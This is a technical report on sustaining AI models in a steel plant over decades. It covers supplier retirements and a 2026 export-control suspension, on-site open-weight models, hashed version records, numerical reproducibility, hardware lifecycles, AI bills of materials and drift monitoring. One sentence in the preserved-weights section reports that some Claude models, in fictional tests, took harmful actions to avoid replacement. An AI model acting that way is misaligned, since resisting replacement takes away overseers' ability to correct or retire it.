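On Friday 12 June 2026, the US government applied export controls to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then Anthropic's newest models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the government told the company in a letter to cut off access for foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, and that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone,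 according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

The government lifted the controls on 30 June. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also confirmed this. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, after 19 days. Even an American mill with only American staff would have lost the models, and it could not have approved a replacement in that time under the six-month procedure.

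The model behaved slightly differently when it returned. According to RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, Anthropic said that Fable 5 would fall back to an older model, Opus 4.8, for some routine tasks, including coding and debugging. A furnace assistant might never do either, but the works would have to check by repeating at least some of its approval tests, even though the model's name had not changed.

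A second approved model from another supplier would shorten such an interruption but would require doing all the revalidation twice. For an assistant that looks things up, a cheaper option is to keep the paper manuals current and have operators occasionally work a shift without the assistant.

### Why suppliers retire models, and what customers say

The reason suppliers explain most clearly for retiring models is the cost of serving them. A supplier has to keep a model's weights loaded on expensive computers to answer requests, even if only a few customers still use it. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) describes the cost and complexity of keeping models available as roughly proportional to the number of models. Google cited capacity when it closed the Gemini 2.5 models to new users in September 2026.

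Old models also take up engineers' attention and make the catalogue harder to use. In an email to customers, reproduced on its forum as *Deprecation notice*, OpenAI said it was retiring a group of models to improve reliability and make choosing a model simpler. Both OpenAI and Anthropic also say that newer models are safer. This matters to a plant because retirement also removes the old model's faults. But a model that is safer for the general public may still be wrong about a particular furnace, and an assistant that refuses more requests could be less useful to an operator with a burner problem.

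Customers complain mostly about losing behaviour they have built around. In one thread on the OpenAI Developer Community forum, a user asks OpenAI to keep GPT-4.1 until a "Genuine Behavioral Replacement" exists. In another, a user objects that OpenAI is shutting down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 "without required notice", and the dates support this complaint. These threads have only a few hundred views each, and none of their titles mentions a factory, so they are weak evidence of how many customers care. But the problem is more expensive for a plant, because it has paid to approve the old behaviour.

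Complaints can delay a retirement. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from its ChatGPT app when it released GPT-5, then brought it back because some paying users said they needed more time. A few months later, on 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February but keep it available to software developers. A plant whose operators used the model through ChatGPT would have had 15 days to prepare.

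### Preserved weights

In November 2025 Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included researchers' interest in past models and the possibility, which it calls speculative, that models have experiences that matter morally. It also cited a safety risk, because some Claude models in fictional test scenarios took harmful actions to avoid replacement when they had no other recourse. The company hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point.

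None of this keeps the furnace assistant running, because Anthropic stores a retired model's weights but no longer runs the model to answer the works' requests. The company has not promised to restart a model for a customer or hand over a copy, and the commitment does not mention customers' fine-tuned versions. Anthropic would also have to survive for the full 25 years. Even with a copy, the works would need hardware and software that could still run it.

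Preserving a model's weights could help investigators after an accident. If they wanted to know whether the assistant had given an operator bad advice, Anthropic could in principle load the old weights and ask the model the same question again, which would be impossible if the weights had been deleted.

### Keeping an open-weight model on site

Some developers, such as Meta and DeepSeek, publish their models' weights for anyone to download. If a plant keeps such a model on its own server, no supplier can switch it off, even if a government orders it to. A plant that rents an open-weight model from a cloud service still faces retirement dates. Microsoft's schedule, for example, listed several of Meta's Llama 3.1 models for retirement in June 2026 and several DeepSeek models for July. But users of those models could download the weights and run them elsewhere, which users of a closed model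 cannot do.

Anthropic bears the cost of serving a growing catalogue of models to millions of people, whereas the plant, if it runs its own, needs only one model for a few dozen operators. It does have to buy a server that will sit idle for much of the day, replace it as it ages, and hire someone who understands it. A small model that finds pages in burner manuals doesn't need to match the newest hosted models.

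The main objection to an on-site model is that nobody is obliged to correct it. By the time engineers somewhere discover that it misreads tables of gas pressures, its developer may have moved on to later models years before. Unless a contract covers this, the works must find out about the fault and arrange the repair itself.

Hosted models have only a limited advantage when faults need correcting. Microsoft says that the weights of generally available models on Foundry are fixed and that security patches do not affect their answers. A correction to the model itself would therefore normally arrive as a new model, which the plant has to approve like any other. The supplier may hear of faults sooner, and it can adjust the filters around the model. But the plant can also put filters around an on-site model, and can choose when to retrain it.

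For a 25-year deployment, an open-weight model run on site is the better choice wherever suddenly losing the model would disrupt production, provided the plant has someone to maintain it. A hosted model is reasonable for the assistant that searches the manuals, because the operators can do without it for three weeks.

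## Recording a model so that it can be restored decades later

A plant that keeps a model on site must be able to reinstall it. The burner network will probably outlast its server, and perhaps the careers of the engineers who trained it. In 2046 someone may need to install the network on a machine that nobody has designed yet and show that it still gives the same gas and air settings.

### Why the weights are not enough

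A version number is not enough to identify which model a plant has. ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a widely used file format for trained models, has a field for the number, but the rules for using it are only recommendations, so a contractor can retrain the network without changing the number.

The weights are better evidence, but they cover only the middle of the calculation. First, a program reads the probes and meters, converts each reading to the scale the engineers used in training, and feeds the readings to the network in a fixed order. After the network runs, thresholds limit how far the gas and air targets may move. A language model's answers also depend on its prompt (the standing instructions its developers put before each question) and on any documents a search program retrieves for it, such as pages of the burner manual.

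Suppose a temperature probe reports its reading as a percentage of a range from 0 to 1,400°C. A technician replaces it with one whose range goes up to 1,600°C, and nobody updates the input settings. At 1,200°C the new probe reports 75 per cent, which the program converts to 1,050°C. The network then signals for more gas in a furnace that is already hot enough, even though its weights have not changed.

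The remaining influences on the output are the runtime (the program that does the network's arithmetic), the compiler that turned this program into machine instructions, the precision of the numbers, and the processor. Changing one of these usually affects the output much less than a wrong sensor range does, but the effect is harder to notice.

### A version record for the burner network

The imaginary record below would let someone rebuild the burner network. Each file has a cryptographic hash, a code that a standard program computes from the file's contents. The common SHA-256 method produces a 64-character code for a file of any size, and changing one digit in the file changes the code completely. The table shows the first eight characters of each hash.

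| Part | Contents | File | SHA-256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Burner network 3.1, approved 12 March 2026, replaces 3.0 | approval.pdf | 7c1e04ab |
| Weights | 6,786 weights, 32-bit floating point, ONNX operator set 21 | burner.onnx | e93b5d20 |
| Inputs | 38 readings in order, with each sensor's tag, position, unit and range | inputs.csv | 18fa62c7 |
| Scaling | Average and spread of each reading in the training data | scaling.csv | b40d97e1 |
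| Thresholds | Limits on gas and air targets, largest change per minute, conditions for switching to the fallback controller | limits.csv | 5a2cf813 |
| Surrounding program | Source code, compiler version and compiler settings | source.zip | c6718e4f |
| Runtime | ONNX Runtime 1.20, standard processor routines, one thread | runtime.zip | 02d9ab36 |
| Server | Processor model and instruction set, copy of the whole disk | server.img | f15e70c8 |
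| Reference version | The network written out in the programming language C | burner.c | 83b6124d |
| Tests | 2,000 sets of raw readings with expected targets, plus the result of each layer for 20 of them | tests.csv | 9de4c05a |
| Tolerance | 0.3 percentage points of air flow, with the calculation | tolerance.pdf | 64f82b19 |
| Training data | List of data files and their hashes, sensor history, training program, random seed | training.csv | ad307f5e |
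| Base model, prompt, retrieved documents | None | – | – |

A hash shows whether a file has changed since the hash was recorded, but not whether the file was correct to begin with. An intruder who can alter the files can also alter a list of hashes stored beside them, so the works should keep a signed copy of the record somewhere else. The network is also small enough to print. Its weights fill 14 pages at 500 numbers a page.

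For the hosted language model, the works can save only the model's name, the prompt, the manual pages, and a dated set of questions and answers. It cannot record the supplier's hardware, which can also affect the model's output. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) shows one model scoring the answers "yes" and "no" differently on different combinations of software and graphics processor. The result can even depend on how busy the server is, because handling several requests together can change the order in which the processor adds numbers (*Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, 2026).

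### Why new hardware gives slightly different numbers

The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the result, because the computer rounds as it goes. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, then loses the second 4 in the same way. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real processors keep far more digits, but a network adds thousands of products, and different processors split these sums differently. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that the matrix circuits in each generation of NVIDIA graphics processors also round differently.

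*INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra, 2026) reports what happened when a small image-classification network ran with the same weights, images and processor but the runtime used a different set of arithmetic routines. All 1,000 outputs changed, though no image moved to a different category. On average the first 15 of 23 binary digits still matched, which is agreement to roughly one part in 30,000, but in the worst case only three did. The paper also cites earlier work in which one program, running the same network on 75 computers with x86 processors (the usual kind in servers), produced as many as 26 different versions of the output.

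The failure rate in this experiment is either 100 per cent or zero, depending on whether the owner needs identical numbers or only the same decision. The burner network falls between these cases. It sends a number to the gas and air controllers, but a valve can't respond to a difference of one part in 30,000. These figures are for rerunning a finished model, which is easier than repeating its training.

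In one trial by Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra, the runtime accepted a request for one set of routines but used the other and gave no error message. An engineer filling in a version record should therefore copy the name of the routines from the log of an actual run.

Software makers promise identical results from repeated runs only under narrow conditions. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* reports that Intel's mathematics library repeats its results only if the program, the type of processor instructions and the number of parallel threads stay the same. The "deterministic mode" of PyTorch, a popular program for training models, applies only within one release on one platform.

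Engineers can get identical outputs on different machines if they plan for it. When Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra converted their network to 8-bit whole numbers, all 5,000 outputs matched across four small computers, because adding whole numbers involves no rounding. Some x86 processors would produce different outputs because they cap large running totals. The conversion also changes the weights, so a plant would have to approve the result as a new model. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) went further and specified every step, and a language model then gave identical results on x86 and ARM, the other main processor family.

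Engineers could record the burner network more simply, as portable C with its rounding done in software. In *From Compression to Deployment* (2026), a small model written this way gave identical predictions on two very different microcontrollers. Code written this way is slow, but the burner network runs only once a minute. An engineer can run the recorded C version as a reference on almost any future machine.

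### Stored tests and a tolerance

The 2,000 test cases should cover a full furnace, a nearly empty one, burners switched off, and readings at the edges of the operating envelope. They should contain raw sensor readings, because a test that starts with scaled numbers would miss an error in the scaling.

Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, show how to derive a tolerance for models in aircraft. Let R be the largest error the plant can accept and E the original model's largest error on the test cases. The new installation may then differ from the original by at most

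tolerance = R − E

If the works can accept an air setting 1.0 percentage point away from the correct one, and the original network was never more than 0.7 points away, the copy can differ from the original by up to 0.3 points. Even if both errors go in the same direction, they add up to no more than 1.0. If the original was already off by as much as 1.0 points, the copy has to match it exactly. The guarantee covers only the inputs in the test set, so choosing them carefully matters.

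Valot and colleagues distinguish four levels of detail for describing a model. The first is the mathematics alone, the second adds the number format, the third adds the order of every operation, and the fourth assigns each operation to particular hardware. The fourth level gives an exact copy but takes the most work to specify and reproduce. A plant with 0.3 points to spare can use a less detailed level.

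### Restoring the network in 2046

Suppose the server fails in February 2046 and the works has no spare. An engineer finds the record and computes the hash of every file. The weights file still matches its recorded hash, but the disk copy doesn't, because part of the storage has decayed.

The engineer loads the weights into a current runtime, compiles the surrounding program and runs the 2,000 tests. The largest difference is 0.02 points, well within tolerance. If it had been 0.5, the engineer would have compared each layer's result with the stored one to find where the difference began. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra used this method to trace a difference in their network to its first layer.

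The tests use readings from 2026, so they cannot show whether today's sensors match the old input list. The engineer walks round the furnace with the list and finds that someone replaced a probe in 2038 with one that has a wider range. After correcting the range, the engineer checks the live reading against a portable thermometer. The network can then go through shadow running and approval.

### What ONNX promises

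An ONNX file describes a network as a series of operators, each a single step such as multiplying the inputs by a table of weights. ONNX groups the operators into numbered sets and does not change the meaning of an operator within a set. To change how an operator behaves, the developers must publish a new version in a new set. The file records which set it uses, and a runtime that does not support every operator in that set must reject the file. An engineer in 2046 should therefore be able to find out what each step in the burner file means.

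The ONNX format does not specify how a program carries out each step, so the same file gives slightly different numbers on different machines. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) argues that ONNX files contain too little detail to check how an installed network really behaves. It also reports that rounding differences are large enough to invalidate many mathematical proofs of a network's safety.

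Software suppliers differ in which old model files they promise to keep reading. ONNX Runtime's developers say that new versions will run every model that worked before, back to operator set 7. NVIDIA's *ONNX Opset Guide* lists official support for only sets 9 to 25 in TensorRT 11, the company's own runtime. STMicroelectronics' *MCU* page lists sets 7 to 27 for its microcontroller tool, but the tool imports only some of their operators. ONNX supplies a program that converts files between sets, but the works would have to repeat its tests after using it. The format dates from 2017, so no such promise has yet been tested for even ten years. The works should therefore also keep its copy of the runtime and the C version.

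### How long suppliers sell the processors

A model inside a device may need a particular AI processor. NVIDIA's *Jetson Product Lifecycle* gives dates for the company's small AI computers, which equipment makers build into their products. Connect Tech, which makes hardware for these computers, adds the newer T4000 in its own *Jetson Product Lifecycle*. NXP guarantees its i.MX 8 and i.MX 9 processors for at least 15 years. For comparison, the table includes an industrial controller without AI, from Siemens' *SIMATIC S7-1200* announcement.

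| Product | New units available until | Time left in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Jetson T4000 | January 2036 | 9 years |
| NVIDIA Jetson T5000 | August 2035 | Nearly 9 years |
| NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin Industrial | July 2033 | 6½ years |
| NVIDIA Jetson AGX Xavier Industrial | First July 2031, now July 2027 | 7 months |
| NXP i.MX 8 and i.MX 9 | At least 15 years in all | Varies by chip |
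| Siemens S7-1200, first generation | October 2027, spare parts until about 2036 | 10 months, about 9 years for spares |

A furnace that starts up in 2027 and lasts 40 years will run until 2067. A 15-year guarantee on a processor covers less than half of that. Buying spares helps only for a while, since NVIDIA's *Step into the Future of Industrial-Grade Edge AI* gives the Orin Industrial an operating lifetime of 10 years. A plant that installed its last spare in July 2033 could count on it until 2043.

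Suppliers can also bring the dates forward. In 2026 a memory shortage led NVIDIA to end several older modules early. Connect Tech's *PCN #: CTIU-00115 / CTIU-00116* notice lists the Xavier Industrial among them. CNX Software's *NVIDIA phases out several Jetson modules due to high LPDDR4 RAM prices* (2026) reports that Connect Tech took its last orders on 1 July 2026 and will make its last shipments on 15 July 2027, four years before the date NVIDIA had published.

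Software support can end while the hardware still works. Drives & Controls, a trade magazine, describes an AI module for Siemens controllers built around Intel's Movidius Myriad X chip. According to a reply on Intel's support forum, Intel dropped support for all Movidius accelerators in the 2023.0 release of its OpenVINO runtime. Siemens' customers may not notice if Siemens maintains its own software for the module, but they should ask whether it does. Owners of any such device should also ask for a version of the model that runs on an ordinary processor.

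### Bills of materials for AI

The works can write a full record of a network its own staff trained, but it needs the supplier's help to record one in a product it buys. CISA and its partners tell owners to require a software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of a product's components, and to ask where the product's AI models came from. Their December 2025 guidance treated the minimum contents of an SBOM as the same for AI as for other software. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), published in July with agencies from several countries, says AI systems may need more.

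In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) proposed a voluntary list of 50 items to record. They include the model's hash and the method used to compute it, the models it descends from, how its inputs are prepared, the origin and hash of each dataset, the runtime software, the hardware, and a link to known vulnerabilities. Anyone compiling the list without access to the model file may enter "unknown" for the hash. The list has no item for recording which sensor feeds which input, or for test readings with expected outputs, so a plant still needs its own record of these.

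Suppliers can deliver such lists in CycloneDX or SPDX, two formats that software can search. A proposal for the checking tool sbomqs' *Minimum Elements* fits the AI items into CycloneDX by recording the model as a component with its own type, its training in a "model card", and each dataset as a separate component. SPDX has had separate profiles for AI models and datasets since version 3.0.

The entry for the base model is most useful when someone announces a flaw in that model. The works might own a manual assistant, a maintenance planner and a report writer, sold by three suppliers under different names but all built on the same open-weight model. If researchers find that this model misreads tables of gas pressures, an owner with complete lists can find all three products in minutes. Without the lists, the owner has to ask every supplier. Once the owner has found the products, it knows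 which ones to test first, though some may not have the flaw because the supplier's further training may have removed it.

### Keeping the training data

Engineers retraining the burner network for the nearly empty furnace will want the original records as well as new ones, so that the network does not get worse under other conditions.

Storage is a small problem for ordinary sensors. Five hundred sensors read once a second for ten years produce about 1.3 terabytes at eight bytes a reading, which fits on one disk. But a camera that saves a 500-kilobyte image every second produces nearly 16 terabytes a year.

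Confidentiality is harder to manage. CISA and its partners warn that temperatures, pressures and flow rates can reveal what a plant is doing, and that a model trained on them may retain some of this information. A competitor could learn from the furnace records which steels the works makes and how it heats them. The works must therefore protect the archive, and probably the weights, for as long as it keeps them. If a contractor holds the only copy, the works may also lose it when the contractor closes.

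The records also become harder to interpret. A column headed "TT-104" is of little use in 2046 if nobody knows that technicians moved the probe in 2033, or that it read 15 degrees too high throughout 2029. The archive should include the dates of such changes, the calibration certificates and the old drawings. Engineers should record each change when they make it, because nobody will be able to reconstruct it from the readings alone.

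Retraining a network from even a perfect archive seldom reproduces it exactly. Training starts from random weights and involves vast numbers of rounded additions, so a second run on different hardware usually ends with different weights. Developers can avoid this, as *OPEN-1B* (2026) shows with a language model whose training steps anyone can recheck, bit for bit, on several kinds of processor. A network with 6,786 weights would take far less computation to train this way, but the developers have to make the arithmetic reproducible before the first run. If the plant loses an ordinary network's weights and retrains it from the archive, it has a new model and must approve it as one.

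## Detecting when a model no longer fits its plant

A version record can show that a burner network has the same weights in 2046 as in 2026, but not whether the furnace has changed. Owners of older fitted models have dealt with this problem, called drift, for decades.

### Changed inputs and changed relations

The furnace's emission model estimates NOx from gas flow, air flow, temperature and a few other measurements. If orders fall and the works runs the furnace half-empty, the readings move into a range where the engineers collected few training records. Only the inputs have changed, and the flame behaves as it always has, but the model is now extrapolating beyond most of its training data.

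Suppose the plant installs new burners that produce less NOx. Gas flow, air flow and temperature may stay the same, but a combination of readings that used to correspond to 120 parts per million (ppm) of NOx now corresponds to 80. The model still estimates 120. The relation between input and output has changed, and someone has to measure the NOx to detect this because the inputs don't show it.

The cost of detection depends largely on whether the plant is checking the model's inputs or the relation between those inputs and the output. A computer can check inputs every minute for almost nothing. Checking the relation requires a true value of the output, which may come once a day from a laboratory or once a quarter from a contractor with a portable analyser. A fault that the model has had since training can also appear when the inputs change, so an alarm alone does not prove drift.

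### What changes in a plant

Sensors become less accurate as they age. A furnace probe that has spent years in the heat may read 15 degrees low, and the burner network then adds gas to a furnace that is already hot enough. Kaneko, Arakawa and Funatsu, in *Development of the new soft sensor method*, list sensor drift among the reasons soft sensors lose accuracy. Replacing the probe corrects the reading at once, which causes errors if engineers have meanwhile retrained the network on the low readings. A new probe with a different range causes the scaling error described earlier.

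Many furnaces use their exhaust gas to warm incoming air in a heat exchanger. As deposits build up on the exchanger, a process called fouling, the air arrives cooler and the same flow of fuel gas heats the steel less. Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* gives exchanger fouling as an example of a small change that degrades a controller's model. The same journal's *Monitoring, best practices maintain APC applications* notes that catalysts in chemical plants lose strength in a similar way. Fouling is slow, but cleaning reverses it in a day, so a model fitted to the dirty exchanger is wrong once the exchanger has been cleaned.

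A plant may also change its raw material or fuel. If the gas company blends in hydrogen, each cubic metre of gas carries less energy and needs less air to burn. Unless a sensor measures the blend, the network's input shows only a normal gas flow, so it sets too much air. Changed business conditions can have a similar effect. Oil & Gas Journal describes a controller tuned while a plant was selling everything it could make. When demand falls, managers want low costs instead of high output, and the controller has to operate at limits where nobody tested it.

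Equipment changes can be abrupt. Kano and Ogawa, in *The State of the Art in Advanced Chemical Process Control in Japan*, describe a soft sensor at an ethylene plant that estimated the aromatic compounds in gasoline. Software refitted it every 24 hours, when the laboratory result came in. Around the hundredth day of a 300-day trial, the plant changed the pressure of a compressor, and the estimates were biased from then on because daily updating was too slow for such a sudden change.

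Replacing equipment with another unit of the same type can still count as a change to the plant. *Development of Predictive Emissions Monitoring System Using Open Source Machine Learning Library* (Si, Tarnoczi and colleagues, 2019) describes how researchers in Taiwan applied an emission model that worked at one power station to a unit of the same size and type at another. The model did not transfer because the two units differed in condition, operation and maintenance. *Virtual Sensing Technology in Process Industries* (Kano and Fujiwara, 2013) also lists differences between individual machines among the main practical problems with soft sensors.

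Finally, operators adapt to the model. *Model Predictive Control in Industry* (Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues) describes operators who switch a controller off whenever they do not understand its moves, and others who leave everything to it and blame it for every problem. Some narrow the limits on what it may do. On the furnace, operators who have learned that the network gives too much air might reduce the air by hand. The furnace then runs well and nobody reports a fault, but the plant's records mix the network's decisions with the operators' corrections, and engineers may later train a new model on those records.

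### The claim that most controllers are soon off

The longest record of ageing models comes from model predictive control, which the industry usually counts as advanced process control (APC). According to Control Global's *Plan ahead for APC maintenance* (2020), owners who do not regularly maintain their models turn off about 65 per cent of their APC projects in the second and third years. *APC maintenance scheduling* (Mayo, Rhinehart and Madihally) cites reports that after 18 to 24 months more than half of installations are gone or perform no better than the plant did before APC. *Advanced process control maintenance capital project management and continuous improvement*, a dissertation, puts the typical life of a project at 18 to 48 months, on process units that last 20 to 30 years.

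Control Global gives three sources for the 65 per cent figure: a private conversation in 2018, a consultancy's 2008 report, and the 2006 Oil & Gas Journal article, which divides predictive controllers into four groups.

| What happens to the controller | Support it receives | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fails within months of starting up | Not stated | 25% |
| Fails within about three years | Inadequate support, no monitoring | 40% |
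| Keeps working with reduced benefits | Good support, no monitoring | 25% |
| Delivers increased benefits | Adequate support and online monitoring | 10% |

The top two groups add up to 65 per cent, which is probably the source of the later figure. If so, the figure's meaning changed, because in the 2006 article the shares refer to all controllers, not just neglected ones, and 25 of the 65 points are controllers that fail within months, not in the second and third years. The article cites no source for the four shares. Its author, David Shook, was chief technical officer of Matrikon, a supplier to the industry, and the article's second part was to present a software product for maintaining such controllers.

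The same article is a source for the claim that value halves within three years. It cites a 2003 conference paper by Treiber and colleagues and says that applications delivering only half their original value by then are common, which is a weaker claim than an average loss of half. Honeywell, which sells monitoring software to prevent the loss, reports an average loss of 30 to 50 per cent within three years in *Sustaining Advanced Process Control Benefits with Digital Twin Enabled Platforms*, based on a survey of users.

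The 2006 article also reports more favourable figures, taken from a 2002 article by den Bakker and colleagues. Advanced controllers were on 86 per cent of the time in a survey by Shell and 77 per cent in a study of ethylene plants by Solomon, a benchmarking company. Emerson, which sells controllers with built-in maintenance tools, claims nearly 100 per cent for recent projects.

These numbers cannot all describe the same controllers, because if 65 per cent of a group were permanently off, the group's average uptime could not exceed 35 per cent. Most likely, the surveys covered controllers their owners still considered in service, many of them at large companies with specialist staff, whereas Shook counted every controller ever started up.

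A controller can also have high uptime but add little value, because an operator can leave it on and narrow its limits until it can barely move anything. If a controller that once ran all the time now runs 86 per cent of the time and delivers half the benefit, its value per hour of running has fallen to 58 per cent of what it was.

The 65 per cent figure is best treated as one supplier's estimate that later writers repeated. The general problem is real, since both operating companies and suppliers report it. But a controller may be switched off for reasons other than drift.

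In *Why Some APC Applications Lose Performance Over Time*, Moreira, Neumann and Oliveira of Braskem, a Brazilian plastics company, list about 30 causes drawn from 11 polymer production lines at seven sites. Poor process models are only one of these causes, and roughly two-thirds concern people and management. For example, an operator may be reluctant to turn a controller back on because nobody has explained why it was turned off. Staff leave and take their knowledge with them, new product recipes arrive before anyone updates the model, and corrections take too long. The list gives no frequencies, so it can't show which causes matter most, but Shook also thought the organisational causes were more critical than the technical ones.

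McKinsey's *The potential of advanced process controls in energy and materials* describes a North American pulp and paper mill where most operators distrusted the advanced controls and ran the mill by hand. Engineers had never set up some of the controllers properly, and nobody had calibrated certain critical sensors, so a better model would have made little difference.

### Better evidence on ageing

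Kano and Ogawa's 2009 survey of Japanese chemical and refining companies covered 439 soft sensors. The most common problem, named in 29 per cent of answers, was accuracy that deteriorated because the process had changed. Another 7 per cent named poor accuracy when operating conditions changed, and 7 per cent named accuracy that had been inadequate since installation. Most of the sensors were simple linear regressions and only three were neural networks, so ageing also affects models much simpler than modern AI.

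The same survey covered 305 predictive controllers. When asked about maintenance, 44 per cent of respondents cited the difficulty of passing on engineering skills, and 33 per cent cited responding to deteriorating performance. Predictive controllers can tolerate fairly bad models, because they measure the result of each move and correct the next one. Kano and Ogawa mention stable operation with errors of about 50 per cent in the model's parameters. A soft sensor gets no such correction unless someone compares its output with a real measurement.

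Newer work measures ageing directly. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, took 32 sets of records from hospitals, airlines, weather stations and the stock market, and trained four common types of model on each. They repeatedly picked a random date, trained a model on the year before it and tested the model on data from a later date. They then calculated

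relative error = (average squared error at the later date) ÷ (average squared error at training)

A result of 1 means that the model's squared error has not grown. At 2 it has doubled, so the typical error is about 41 per cent larger. The researchers ran 20,000 such trials and found degradation in 91 per cent of the 128 combinations of model and data.

How a model ages matters more to a plant than the 91 per cent figure, which includes mild cases. Some models got gradually worse. One neural network stayed accurate for about a year and then failed abruptly, while a linear model trained on the same records remained accurate. In other cases the typical error hardly changed but the spread of errors widened, so a monthly average would have looked fine while individual predictions became unreliable.

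A model with fixed weights always gives the same output for the same input, so its errors can grow only if the inputs or their relation to the quantity being predicted have changed. Vela and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that ageing is separate from data drift because some models failed on data that looked steady. Their result does show that people can't spot the changes that matter by looking at a chart of the data. None of their records came from an industrial plant, and Forbes and colleagues write that most chemical processes do not change quickly or often, so models may age more slowly there.

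At least one neural model in a refinery lasted well. *7 Years After*, by Biondo, Bonavita and Nicastro, describes a unit at Gela in Sicily that turns heavy oil residue into coke and lighter fuels. In 1997 the refinery installed a predictive controller and three neural networks that estimated product quality. In seven years the supplier had to maintain the system only once, to recalibrate one of the networks. The controller was on about 94 per cent of the time in its first six months, and later almost all the time that both sections of the furnace were running. In the summer of 2004 the estimates for one product were still within 1.43 per cent of the laboratory's values on average.

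Employees of the refinery and its supplier, ABB, wrote the paper, and successes are more likely to be written up than failures. The system also used laboratory results to correct the networks' estimates, so the small error in 2004 does not show that the networks alone had stayed accurate. Gela's operators had manuals and training in Italian, and they restarted the controller after every shutdown without calling an engineer. Braskem's list suggests that these practices mattered at least as much as the mathematics.

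A controller from Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, may be another stable case. Yokogawa trained it by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. In early 2022 the controller ran a distillation column at a Japanese chemical plant for 35 days. The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown, which is encouraging because a column can behave differently after maintenance, and the plant's owner, ENEOS Materials, formally adopted the controller in March 2023. But the trial lasted only about a year, and the network that failed abruptly in Vela and colleagues' study had also been accurate for about that long.

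### Watching the inputs

The simplest input check compares each reading with its range in the training data. It misses combinations of readings that never occurred in training. On the furnace, gas flow and air flow normally rise and fall together. High gas flow with low air flow is unusual and possibly dangerous, but the check misses it if each flow is within its own range.

A distance called Hotelling's T² catches such combinations. The engineers first express each reading as z, the number of standard deviations above or below its average in training. For two readings with correlation r, the distance is

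T² = (z₁² − 2 × r × z₁ × z₂ + z₂²) ÷ (1 − r²)

Suppose r is 0.9. If gas and air are both 1.5 standard deviations above average, T² is 2.4. If gas is 1.5 above and air 1.5 below, T² is 45.

The engineers then choose a limit. If the readings follow a bell curve, the probability p that a normal pair exceeds the limit L by chance gives

L = −2 × ln(p)

A false-alarm probability of one in 1,000 gives a limit of 13.8. The burner network runs once a minute, or 1,440 times a day, so the operators would get between one and two false alarms a day and would soon ignore them. To get only one a year, the engineers need a limit of 26.3. The pair with a T² of 45 exceeds both limits, but a milder mismatch, with gas one standard deviation high and air one low, has a T² of 20 and would set off the alarm only at the lower limit.

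The network has 38 inputs, so the engineers would use the matrix version of the formula and a higher limit. Real readings do not follow a bell curve, and each minute's readings closely resemble the previous minute's, so false alarms come in clusters. It is safer to run the check on a few months of records from a healthy furnace and set the limit from the alarms that result.

In *Integration of Product Quality Estimation and Operating Condition Monitoring for Efficient Operation*, Kamohara, Takinami and colleagues combined a soft sensor at an ethylene plant with a monitoring system that tests whether the soft sensor is still valid. Kano and Ogawa explain that such monitoring is needed because a model fitted to data isn't valid outside the conditions covered by that data, and product quality suffers if operators trust it there. An input alarm doesn't prove that the estimate is wrong, since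 a model may happen to extrapolate well. Input monitoring can also miss an inaccurate estimate, as it would with the new burners in the earlier example, which would never set off an alarm.

### Watching the errors

To detect a changed relation, the engineers compare estimates with true values. A single large error may be chance, so they look for small errors that keep pointing the same way. A common method, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, keeps a running total S:

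new S = the larger of 0 and (old S + e ÷ σ − 0.5)

Here e is the measured value minus the estimate, and σ is the standard deviation of e when the model is healthy. The alarm sounds when the total S passes 5. A second total, with the sign of e reversed, detects estimates that are too high.

Suppose σ is 4 ppm and the emission model starts to read 6 ppm low. Each measurement then adds 6 ÷ 4 − 0.5 = 1 to the total on average, and S passes 5 after about six measurements. According to standard statistical tables, a model that still fits its plant sets off one of the two alarms by chance about once in 465 measurements. How much time passes before either kind of alarm depends on how often somebody measures.

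| One true value every | Time to detect a 6 ppm error | Time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Minute | 6 minutes | 8 hours |
| Day | 6 days | 15 months |
| Week | 6 weeks | 9 years |
| Quarter | 17 months | 116 years |

The first row is too optimistic, because errors a minute apart are rarely independent. A plant with a continuous analyser should average its readings or raise the alarm limit. A plant that measures once a quarter could lower the limit, since more than one false alarm a century would be acceptable, but it would still need several quarters to detect an error of this size.

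If a technician takes a sample at 10:00 and the laboratory records the result at 14:00, the software may compare it with the estimate for 14:00 instead of the one for 10:00. Braskem's list includes such timestamp errors. Many plants also adjust a soft sensor's estimates by the latest difference between the laboratory result and the estimate, as Forbes and colleagues describe. This keeps the estimates useful but hides drift, because the corrected error stays small even as the model gets worse. Engineers should therefore run the CUSUM on the uncorrected estimates.

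The analyser reading used to check a model may itself be wrong. Kano and Ogawa point out that companies usually blame the model when the two disagree, although a blocked sampling pipe can also make the analyser inaccurate. If the inputs look normal but the model and analyser disagree, engineers need a second instrument to find out whether the analyser has failed or the relation between inputs and output has changed.

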